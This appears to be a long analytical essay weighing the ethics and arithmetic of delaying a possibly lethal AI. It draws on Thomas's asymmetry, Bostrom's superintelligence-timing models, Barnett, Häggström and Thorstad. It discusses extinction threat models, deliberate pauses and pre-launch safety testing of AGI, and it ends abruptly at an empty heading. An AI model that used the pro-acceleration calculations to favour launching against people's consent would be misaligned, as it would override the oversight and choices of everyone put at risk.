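Unborn people fall into two groups that need to be counted separately. Ben, born in year 12, exists only because of the delay. Ana's niece Clara, born in year 5, is born with or without the delay, but the delay lets her live to 25 instead of dying at 5. If births and death rates stay at their 2026 level, people alive now and these two groups gain the following.

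| When people are born | Number of people | Life-years gained from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before today | 8.3 billion | 135 billion |
| Between now and year 10 | 1.3 billion | 25 billion |
| Between year 10 and year 30 | 2.65 billion | 26 billion |

A presentist counts only the 135 billion years gained by people alive now. Clara's extra years don't count today because she hasn't been born, but they will count for a presentist who faces the same choice in year 9, when she is four. Two presentists who agree on every fact would therefore value the delay differently if they were asked at different times.

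Many people with person-affecting sympathies would rather count everyone who will exist regardless of which option is chosen. Lewis's example is a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years. Planting it seems to harm its victims, even though none of them is alive at the time. On this view Clara counts and Ben doesn't, so the delay is worth 160 billion life-years.

The two views differ much more for distant catastrophes. Postponing one from year 100 to year 120 is worth practically nothing to a presentist. Someone who counts everyone who will exist anyway would include all the people alive in year 100, each of whom could gain up to twenty years.

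A commenter pointed out to Lewis that small changes in what people do affect when they conceive, and therefore which children they have. If a treaty passed today changes daily life at all, the girl born in year 5 with the treaty would probably be a different girl from the one born without it. Almost no one who has not yet been conceived would exist regardless of what is chosen. Read strictly, the view that was supposed to include Clara therefore leaves her out and comes closer to presentism.

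*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) illustrates the resulting choice between a narrow and a wide view. Suppose one option gives three future people slightly good lives. Another replaces them with three different people whose lives are much better, but makes somebody who exists either way slightly worse off. On a narrow view, the replacement is wrong because the existing person can complain of being worse off, while nobody can complain about the first option. The three people in it have good lives and could not have had better ones. On a wide view, the better lives count in favor of the replacement even though different people live them.

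Thomas sketches how a wide view can work. If one option contains more people than the other, we first compare the people who exist in both, then compare equal numbers of those who exist in only one, and treat the remainder as "excess" people. The excess is only a number, and no particular individuals make it up.

In the running case, suppose the delay changes the identity of everyone not yet born. Without the delay, 1.3 billion people are born before the catastrophe and live 4.9 years on average. With it, about 4 billion are born over the thirty years and live 14.4 years on average. The comparison covers 1.3 billion people on each side, and the other 2.65 billion are excess. If the welfare of the 4 billion is divided in proportion to numbers, those 1.3 billion gain about 9.6 years each, for a total of 13 billion. That is about half of the 25 billion gained by Clara's group, because the average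 now includes babies born just before year 30. Adding the people alive today brings the total gain from the delay to 148 billion life-years.

The choice between these views changes the total number of years gained from 135 billion to 160 billion at most. The totals are close because the catastrophe comes so soon that most of the people whose lives it would cut short are already alive.

### Whether short lives count against the delay

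None of the sums so far counts Ben for or against the delay. The forum author thinks Ben should count against it, because he is born only to die at 18.

Ben's alternatives are 18 years of life or none, so if those years are good, the delay has not made him worse off. Dying at 18 is much worse for him than dying at 80, but nobody in the running case can offer him 80. He can reasonably blame whoever built the AI, but it is much harder to see what complaint he could have against the people who postponed the catastrophe long enough for him to be born.

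But his life might be bad, and many people think that would make a difference. According to the asymmetry, which Thomas defines for cases where nobody else is affected, people ought not to create someone who will certainly have a bad life, but they may choose whether to create someone who will certainly have a good one. The usual reasoning is that a person with a bad life has a complaint about having been created, whereas a happy person who was never created doesn't exist to complain.

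This reasoning can lead to the alarming conclusion that people should never have children and should encourage extinction. In one of Thomas's examples, Adam has a good life in either case, and the choice is whether to add Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. Abel would have a complaint if the three were added, and nobody would have one if they were not. If that complaint decides the choice, the same argument rules out having children at all, since some future lives will always be bad.

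Thomas doesn't find this compelling, and answers with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require people to act and reasons that only justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. The good lives of Eve and Cain may not require anyone to create them, but they can justify accepting the risk of a life like Abel's. Mogensen also argues that the asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children.

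Someone could reject Gert's distinction and still favour the delay, because Ana gains about nineteen years from it, whereas Adam, in Thomas's example, gains nothing from the new arrivals. Suppose good new lives count for nothing and bad ones count in full. The delay gives people alive today 135 billion life-years and creates 2.65 billion people. For the harm to outweigh the benefit, the new lives would have to cancel out an average of 51 good years each. If only one in ten were bad, each bad life would have to cancel out 510.

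Lives that bad are surely rare, though it is debatable how many lives are bad at all. When a commenter questioned whether an average year of human life is good, Lewis cited the 2014 wave of the World Values Survey, in which Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of people said they were happy or very happy, although data were missing for many poorer countries. The commenter replied that evolution may have led people to overrate their own lives. The last months before year 30 could also be frightening, but Ana would face the same fear before year 10, and the running case assumes that dying in year 30 is no worse than dying in year 10.

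Versions of the asymmetry differ over whether good new lives can justify making people who exist anyway worse off. They can't on what Thomas calls a hard view, but sometimes can on a soft view. Both views favour the delay in the running case, where existing people gain. They would differ if enforcing the delay made life so grim that everyone except Ben's group was slightly worse off overall. The delay would then be wrong on a hard view, however good Ben's eighteen years were. On a soft view, his good life could make the delay permissible but would not make it a duty.

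Uncertainty about the catastrophe changes less than one might expect. Thomas proves that, given three principles about treating similar risks alike, a theory for choices with known outcomes also determines what to do when outcomes are uncertain. For the wide, hard view, this means replacing each number of people and each total of welfare with its expected value. If AI had only a 50% chance of killing everyone, whenever it arrived, there would be a 50% chance that Ben is born whether or not AI is delayed, and a 50% chance that his birth depends on the delay. The expected years gained by people alive today would also halve, to about 67 billion, so the balance between them and any bad new lives would stay the same.

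A third option, a harsher delay, causes more problems. Suppose an ordinary delay would give Ana thirty good years instead of ten, and would give Ben and another child lives worth six good years each. The harsher delay would make each child's life worth eighteen good years, but would make Ana's thirty years so hard that they were worth only nine good ones.

On the wide, hard view, each of the three options is worse than one of the others. The ordinary delay is better than no delay by 20, because Ana gains and the children's good lives don't count. The costlier delay is better than the ordinary one by 3, because the children exist either way and their gain of 24 exceeds Ana's loss of 21. But the costlier delay is worse than no delay by 1, because it leaves Ana worse off and the children's lives again don't count.

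Thomas suggests borrowing from voting theory, where majority preferences can form the same kind of circle. Several voting methods break a circle of three by ignoring the narrowest victory. Here that would select the costlier delay, which leaves Ana worse off than no delay at all. In a comment on *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'* (Pablo, 2019), Stijn raised an objection of this form. Another commenter agreed with the calculation but noted that it matters only if the middle option, the ordinary delay, is really available. Without that option, Ana's interests would decide the matter and there would be no delay.

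## Subtracting the benefits of AI that arrive late

The sums so far leave out the good that a safe AI might do. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe AI might find cures that would save many of them. Ana's grandfather gains only two months when the catastrophe moves to year 30, but he might gain centuries from a safe AI that arrived this year. Anyone counting the years that people alive today gain from a delay must also subtract the years they lose by dying before AI medicine arrives.

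Bostrom makes this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which began circulating in February 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone alive today will die even if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades. He therefore compares building it to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the common comparison, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. A heart patient might benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but she could die of the disease while she waits.

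### The 97% threshold

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. He assumes a successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, their remaining life expectancy is (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years whenever *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

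The threshold depends heavily on what the AI achieves. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only when the risk was below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as today's, the threshold would be 67%.

A 97% threshold does not make a 96% risk acceptable. One commenter on Bostrom's paper noted that the simple model scores a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse than the plan, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

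Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which launching raises life expectancy, and that his later models include some of what it omits. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. Those are reasons to think the plan is worse than the gamble, but they don't make the gamble acceptable. Life expectancy is one consideration among several, and so is each of the thresholds below.

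### The timing formula

A real decision-maker could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Bostrom's timing model uses these quantities:

- *t* is the number of years until launch.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *g* is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.
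- *r* is the same rate of progress in continuous form, equal to −ln(1 − *g*).

The risk at launch is then *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and the remaining life expectancy of people alive today is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁

The term before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The term after it is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

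At the best launch date, waiting slightly longer would neither raise nor lower *E*. Setting the slope of *E* to zero gives

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

Suppose the risk is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year. Then *r* is about 0.105, the quantity in brackets is about 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 19%, and about a fifth of the people alive today have died. Average life expectancy is still higher than with an immediate launch, at about 910 years instead of 700.

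Long waits are best only when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and a long wait is unnecessary. If it is very slow, people die while almost nothing improves. With a 20% risk, the best wait is eight months if the risk falls by 10% a year and zero if it falls by 1% a year. With an 80% risk, the best waits at those rates are 13.8 and 14.3 years, respectively. Bostrom's table also gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a commenter who recalculated it found that this is a misprint and that the formula gives 31.4 years.

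### A delay with no safety progress

Bostrom's tables include a row for no safety progress, but he doesn't work out what a pure postponement is worth. The derivation here is therefore not his, though it needs only his expression for *E*. With no progress, the risk is the same number *p* at every date, and the expression simplifies to

*E*(*t*) = 40 + e^(−*t*/40) × [(1 − *p*) × 1,400 − 40]

Waiting longer shrinks the factor e^(−*t*/40). If the quantity in square brackets is positive, a delay of any length lowers life expectancy. If it is negative, any delay raises it. A pure postponement therefore gains life-years only if

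*p* > 1 − (life expectancy without AI ÷ life expectancy with successful AI)

The risk threshold for delaying is 97% if success brings 1,400 years and 33% if it brings 60, the same as for launching now or never. If a short delay is worth having, so is a longer one, so the best policy is either to launch at once or never. This matches Bostrom's table, where, with no progress, launching immediately is best at every listed risk up to 95% and never launching is best at 99%.

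In the running case, moving the launch from year 10 to year 30 gives people more time before it, but some of them die during those twenty years. Each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of 1,400 years. At a constant death rate of 1/40, 31% of the people alive today die between year 10 and year 30, compared with about 22% on the UN life tables. The following table shows the average change in life expectancy for people alive today.

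| Chance that AI kills everyone | Constant death rate | UN life tables |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +12 years | +16 years |
| 99% | +8 years | +13 years |
| 95% | −9 years | +1 year |
| 90% | −31 years | −15 years |
| 50% | −202 years | about −140 years |

If an AI catastrophe is certain, the delay brings the gains calculated for the running case. If there is at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would be safe, the loss of AI medicine outweighs those gains. Using the UN tables, the break-even risk for this delay is about 95% rather than 97%.

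Two presentists who agree about ethics can still disagree about a delay that doesn't reduce the risk from AI. One who is nearly sure that AI means death should want the delay, while one who thinks the odds are even should regard it as a disaster. The second judgment depends on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 years. If it gave them only 60, the same delay at even odds would gain them about three years each, assuming a constant death rate.

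The calculation also treats death as the worst result. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that a powerful few might use AI to keep everyone else in servitude forever. If a failed launch led not to death but to a life as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

### How fast the risk must fall

If safety research does make progress, the same expression for *E* implies that waiting is worthwhile when the yearly fall in risk is greater than *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁. During each year of waiting, 2.5% of people lose their chance of reaching a safe AI, and the small term *m*₁ accounts for the extra year that everyone else lives before the AI arrives.

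The required fall in risk is about 1.2 percentage points a year if the risk starts at 50%, and about 2.2 points if it starts at 10%. It is larger at 10% because the people who die waiting lose a better chance of benefiting from AI. The difference is much greater as a share of the remaining risk, since researchers would have to remove about 2% of a 50% risk each year, but about 22% of a 10% risk.

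These figures overstate how quickly safety research must reduce the risk, because Bostrom's constant 2.5% death rate is about three times the real one for 2026. With the real rate of about 0.8%, the same calculation requires the risk to fall by only about 0.3 percentage points a year from 50%, or 0.6 from 10%. The correction matters most for short delays, because over several decades the people alive today grow old and their death rate rises towards and then above the one Bostrom assumes.

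Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) argues against delay in the same terms. He would accept a one-year delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point because, he says, nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, the number is closer to 620 million, even counting deaths from every cause. His conclusions still match Bostrom's model, in which a ten-point reduction more than justifies a one-year delay at any starting risk of at least 10%, and a one-point reduction doesn't justify a ten-year delay unless the starting risk is above about 94%.

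Barnett focuses on people alive now because he thinks nobody can predict what a delay would do over millions of years. He also argues that nearly every account of how AI could kill everyone assumes extraordinary abilities, and that a system with those abilities could also cure ageing or make billions of people rich. This is a good reason to include the benefits in the sum, but not to expect them, because an AI capable of curing ageing may have other goals. The probability that things go wrong is *p*.

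Barnett's support for accelerating AI depends less on his ethics than on two forecasts. He thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a delay would barely reduce the risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, so stopping AI development would interrupt that process. His examples all involve failures that left people alive to fix them. If a first failure could kill everyone, people could not rely on wide use to learn how to prevent it.

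A pause might also preserve some of the benefits. In reply to Barnett, Guy Raveh suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett doubts this would achieve much. He says that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects the AI that does most for medicine to be the same kind that people worry about: general-purpose AI that can replace workers across the economy. If he is right, a pause would delay nearly all of the benefits, but otherwise the calculations above exaggerate the loss.

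### Discounting, better lives and caution

Few people value a year of life in the 28th century as much as next year, so Bostrom adds a discount rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 present years, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2. With this discount, successful AI makes the rest of a person's life about 1.8 times as valuable, rather than 35 times.

Bostrom next supposes that each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now. Finally, he adds risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though the gamble leaves their average remaining life unchanged. Bostrom represents this by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, in line with studies of how people value longer lives. Doubling the total then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable.

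The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's, and the first three break-even risks follow from his formulas. For the fourth, his tables allow only a range.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk with no safety progress | Best wait if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| And life after AI twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
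| And risk aversion | Between 50% and 80% | 8.4 years |

Discounting changes the waits by only a few years, but it cuts the break-even risk for a pure postponement by more than half. Someone who discounts at 3%, expects no change in the quality of life and thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone should want a delay even if safety research achieves nothing. The well-known 97% figure therefore depends on giving full weight to years many centuries away.

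Discounting can also have the opposite effect. A higher discount rate always favours a later launch when life after AI is no better than life now, because it shrinks the distant reward. But when life after AI is much better, a higher rate favours an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for that better life.

Making the reward larger has a limited effect on how much risk is worth taking. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life after AI would not justify launching at a risk above 34%. Above that level, a year of research adds more value by raising the chance of success than the year's deaths and discounting take away. The risk at the best launch date is still very high by ordinary standards. It is about 21% with all the assumptions in the table.

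### A short pause late in development

The models so far assume that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. He divides the wait into Phase 1, before anyone can build AGI, and Phase 2, a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it widely.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk is 50% today. During Phase 1, the risk falls by 5% a year, to 39%. When AGI arrives, researchers can test it, modify it and use it to help with their work, so the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, and then by 25% over the next year. By then they have solved the easy problems, and the risk falls by only 5% a year, and eventually 2%. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending just as progress slows, and cuts the risk from 39% to 20%.

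If the decision-maker could also speed up Phase 1, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip it, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under this plan, people alive today would accept six extra percentage points of risk to get AI medicine five years sooner.

Bostrom chose the rates of progress to illustrate the pattern, and nobody has measured them. The advice to hurry depends on a burst of safety progress when AGI arrives and on somebody being able to pause then. If competition made a late pause impossible, rushing through Phase 1 would only bring forward a launch with a risk close to 50%. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research is a pause of roughly this kind, but Bostrom's scenarios usually call for months or years.

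Testing can improve on a fixed pause. In another version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the AI is and runs a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. An AI with a 30% chance of killing everyone fails such a test 30% of the time. The best plan then specifies what to do after each result instead of setting a launch date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI already exists, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results justify launching early, and the average risk rises slightly. Tests have no value if the decision-maker would launch regardless of the result.

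### Longer lives without superintelligence

How much people lose by waiting for AI depends on how soon they would otherwise die. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI could slow ageing, they would lose much less. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait fifty years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten years.

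Bostrom also models death rates that fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI becomes possible. If AGI already exists and the risk is 80%, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 years to 18 with a 3% discount rate, and to 34 with a 1.5% rate. If death rates double instead, perhaps because near-AGI systems help people make new weapons, the best pause shortens to 2.6 years. He thinks a sudden rise in death rates is more likely than a sudden fall, since new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most of the world.

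One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that he admits a breakthrough in life extension could change the best launch date considerably, but never estimates how likely one is. If there were a 10% chance that people alive today would live 1,400 years without superintelligence, their average life expectancy without it would be 176 years. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching would then fall from 97% to 87%. If the chance were 50%, it would fall to 49%.

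Bostrom gave no figure in reply. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that it has been slow. He was more pessimistic about people adopting cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks there is a decent chance that the technology has worked for decades, yet hardly anyone uses it. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which is another reason to pause late rather than early. A long wait also leaves people exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other disasters that could kill billions without causing extinction.

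### Who gains from haste

Bostrom's averages obscure conflicts between people. Ana, at 30, can expect to live about 48 more years. Suppose her grandfather has four left. If a successful launch would give each of them 1,400 years, Ana gains from launching now rather than never if the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%, and her grandfather gains if it is below 99.7%. If a successful launch would add only twenty years to each life, those thresholds fall to 29% for Ana and 83% for her grandfather.

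Like the grandfather, the poor and the sick have less to lose and more to gain from a great improvement in living conditions. Many theories of fairness give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If people with few years left count as worse off, the old get extra weight and the best launch date moves earlier. Others think everyone should have about seventy years, and that years beyond that matter much less. On that view the young have the stronger claim, because an early launch could deprive them of a normal lifespan, and the best date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that old age seems less valuable mainly because of illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which successful AI might remove. He also cites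 a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The argument from the badly off assumes that they would get the medicine. One commenter on Bostrom's paper asked why everyone would live longer, rather than only the rich or the citizens of powerful countries. If one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and everyone else gained nothing, the poor would bear the full risk of the launch without benefiting. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and the break-even risk for a pure postponement would be 25%.

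### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that people don't live by this kind of calculation. He said they want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and the world they live in to be one they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He conceded that a wish for the world to survive would need a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had set aside.

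Even a fairly small concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. Another commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for purely selfish people is eight months away and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accepted about 1,008 years, they could wait eleven years, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. The commenter noted that the sacrifice achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress.

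*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would make sense for humanity as a whole, so a technique that lowers the risk of a launch may also lead someone to launch who would otherwise have waited.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what even selfish people want. He writes that an ordinary person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, let alone a risk of 20% or 95%. Some of that reluctance may come from disbelief that anyone could live so long. But if it reflects what people actually prefer, the risk aversion in Bostrom's model is far too low.

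Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. When Kulveit complained that the surgery analogy ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but unlike a patient, who risks only her own life, whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who have refused consent.

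### Ways a pause can backfire

Choosing the best date is useful only if someone can make it happen. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits.

Several side effects of a pause would make the eventual launch more dangerous. Work might continue in secret, or in countries that take less care. An exemption for national security could move AI into the military, where there is less openness and more interest in destructive uses. Campaigning for a pause might draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race between countries. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards, without giving people a chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

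Other items on the list would make the waiting years worse. Enforcement might require a powerful apparatus of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. A recession could leave people fighting over limited resources. States might accuse each other of cheating on a treaty and come into conflict. People would also be exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced, including misuse of existing AI.

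Bostrom also worries about the politics of later decisions. A pause that came too early would seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. If people ignored warnings and no catastrophe followed, those who gave the warnings would lose credibility. Badly written rules might produce paperwork instead of safety. Some campaigners could turn to violence, and AI companies could unite against safety researchers.

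A pause meant to be temporary might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but stands at the edge and keeps putting it off. Even people with consistent preferences could keep extending the pause if those in charge were always fairly young and healthy. Each group would prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference would have replaced it.

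One commenter on Bostrom's paper answered that many of these items describe a pause that fails and don't count against one that works. The commenter also pointed out that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship. This is a good reply to the claim that a successful pause would be harmful. But people can only attempt a pause, without any guarantee that it will succeed, so the decision should also account for the harm from a failed attempt, weighted by how likely failure is.

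The form of the pause affects these dangers. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But the leads he saw in early 2026 were only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers on his list. An effective international ban could avoid the shift to military projects but would be the hardest to lift, because development could not continue in any country. He also suggests a limited agreement in which American and Chinese developers suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their main computing centres are idle.

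Bostrom concludes that his analysis does not by itself support "any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best if only the lifespans of existing people mattered. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said he would not defend the person-affecting standpoint as correct, only as one component of a more complex view. But in the paper's conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without limiting the claim to that standpoint.

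## Valuing the delay when all future people count equally

On the total view, Ben's years count as much as Ana's, so the total includes all three groups from the earlier table. The delay is worth 186 billion life-years, compared with 135 billion for a presentist. The value of prevention rises far more, because it includes everyone who could have lived after year 30. If humanity could survive on Earth for another billion years in roughly today's numbers, the delay would gain only one fifty-millionth of what prevention would save.

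A presentist should give up a guaranteed delay only for a more than 46% chance of preventing the catastrophe, while someone who holds the total view should give it up for any chance above one in fifty million. The second figure is based on the assumption that preventing one catastrophe would secure a billion years for humanity. If people can never be safe for long, the delay is worth a much larger fraction of what prevention is worth.

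### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by calculating how much humanity loses by settling space late. He counted about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed that each could support 10^10 people. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

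Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress, because arriving late loses so little compared with never arriving. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, all equally good. Starting a year late loses one of those years. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point gains 1% of them on average, or 10 million years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of up to 10 million years. The number of people per star doesn't affect the comparison, since it multiplies the loss and the gain equally. Bostrom made an exception for person-affecting views, which his 2026 paper adopts.

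By the same arithmetic, delaying AI by twenty years is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of permanent failure by two millionths of a percentage point. An increase of the same size would make the delay harmful.

A pure postponement does not reduce risk. In the running case, waiting loses nothing of the future in space, because AI kills everyone and nobody ever settles it. But suppose AI has some chance of going well, and people need it to reach the stars. If the stars burn out at the same time regardless of the delay, waiting twenty years loses twenty years of a settled supercluster with ten trillion times as many people as Earth. On Bostrom's population figures, though the calculation is not his, a pure postponement then does more harm than good unless the chance that AI goes well is below about one in ten trillion. If a late start also meant a late finish, as with Ord's moving end date,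 people would lose none of those years and the delay would add twenty more.

### Why the date still matters

Bostrom summarised his conclusion as "Minimize existential risk!" He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripple its prospects. People often summarise the total view similarly, as if only humanity's eventual survival mattered. Taken literally, this summary implies that a catastrophe in year 10 is exactly as bad as one in year 30 or year 30 million, because the eventual probability of catastrophe is 100% in each case.

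The total view doesn't imply that. Bostrom derived the maxim from the aim of maximising expected welfare, and it works as a shortcut when one option is riskier than another, because the difference in risk then outweighs almost everything else. If the risk is the same either way, the option with more welfare is better. The delay in the running case adds the equivalent of 2.5 billion full lifetimes, which is small only in comparison with a billion years.

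The phrase "astronomical waste" has also changed meaning. Bostrom used it for the value lost by settling space late. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite it in favour of protecting the long-term future usually mean the value lost by failing to settle space or settling it badly.

### If people are never safe

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that avoiding one catastrophe would lead to such a long future. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he uses a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and is worth the same amount, *v*, if people survive it.

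Let *V* be the expected value of the future. People have a 1 − *r* chance of getting through this century, which is worth *v*, and they then face the same prospects again, worth *V*. So *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected value of the whole future equals the value of only four centuries.

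Suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries. People get this century for certain and then face the same prospects as before, so the future is worth *v* + *V*, or five centuries instead of four. The gain is one century. It would also be one century if the risk were 1%, because the future would go from 99 centuries to 100. When the risk is higher, removing it raises the chance of surviving this century by more, but the expected future after that is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

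In this model, reducing risk only postpones extinction. Removing this century's risk moves the expected end back by a century, but eventual extinction remains certain. Halving the risk in every century, from 20% to 10%, also leaves it certain and lengthens the expected future from four centuries to nine. All the value comes from the added time, so someone who accepts the model and supports safety work can't dismiss a twenty-year delay on the grounds that it only postpones extinction.

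The delay also compares much better with prevention. Suppose AI will kill everyone in year 10, and preventing that would still leave a constant risk from everything else. The last column of this table applies Thorstad's formula to the running case.

| Risk per century from everything else | Expected future if people prevent the AI catastrophe | Value of the delay as a share of prevention |
|---|---|---|
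| 20% | 4 centuries | About 5% |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 0.02% |
| One in a million | About a million centuries | 0.00002% |

Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth only five years of civilisation in this model, whereas Bostrom's percentage point was worth 10 million years. The values differ because Bostrom's percentage point raises the chance of ever having the billion years, while Thorstad's raises the chance of surviving one century, after which the danger continues.

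Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that confusing total risk over all time with risk per century makes enormous improvements look small. Bostrom (2013) claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, people would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. That is about 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century, and people today have little control over what happens in distant centuries.

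Another of the three mistakes is to ignore the risks that remain after one is removed. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% could cost between $0.13 and $5 per life-year. When Thorstad included a total risk of 20% a century from all causes, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduced the biological risk only in this century, the cost was between $250 and $1,000. Preventing an AI catastrophe likewise saves only the years before something else kills everyone.

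Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one, which would make surviving until then more valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his argument, Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in proportion to the square of its distance from now. If the risk is 20% per century, removing all of this century's risk is worth 45 centuries like the present one. At 0.2%, it is worth about half a million, so growth adds the most value when risk is already low.

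### Whether the danger will pass

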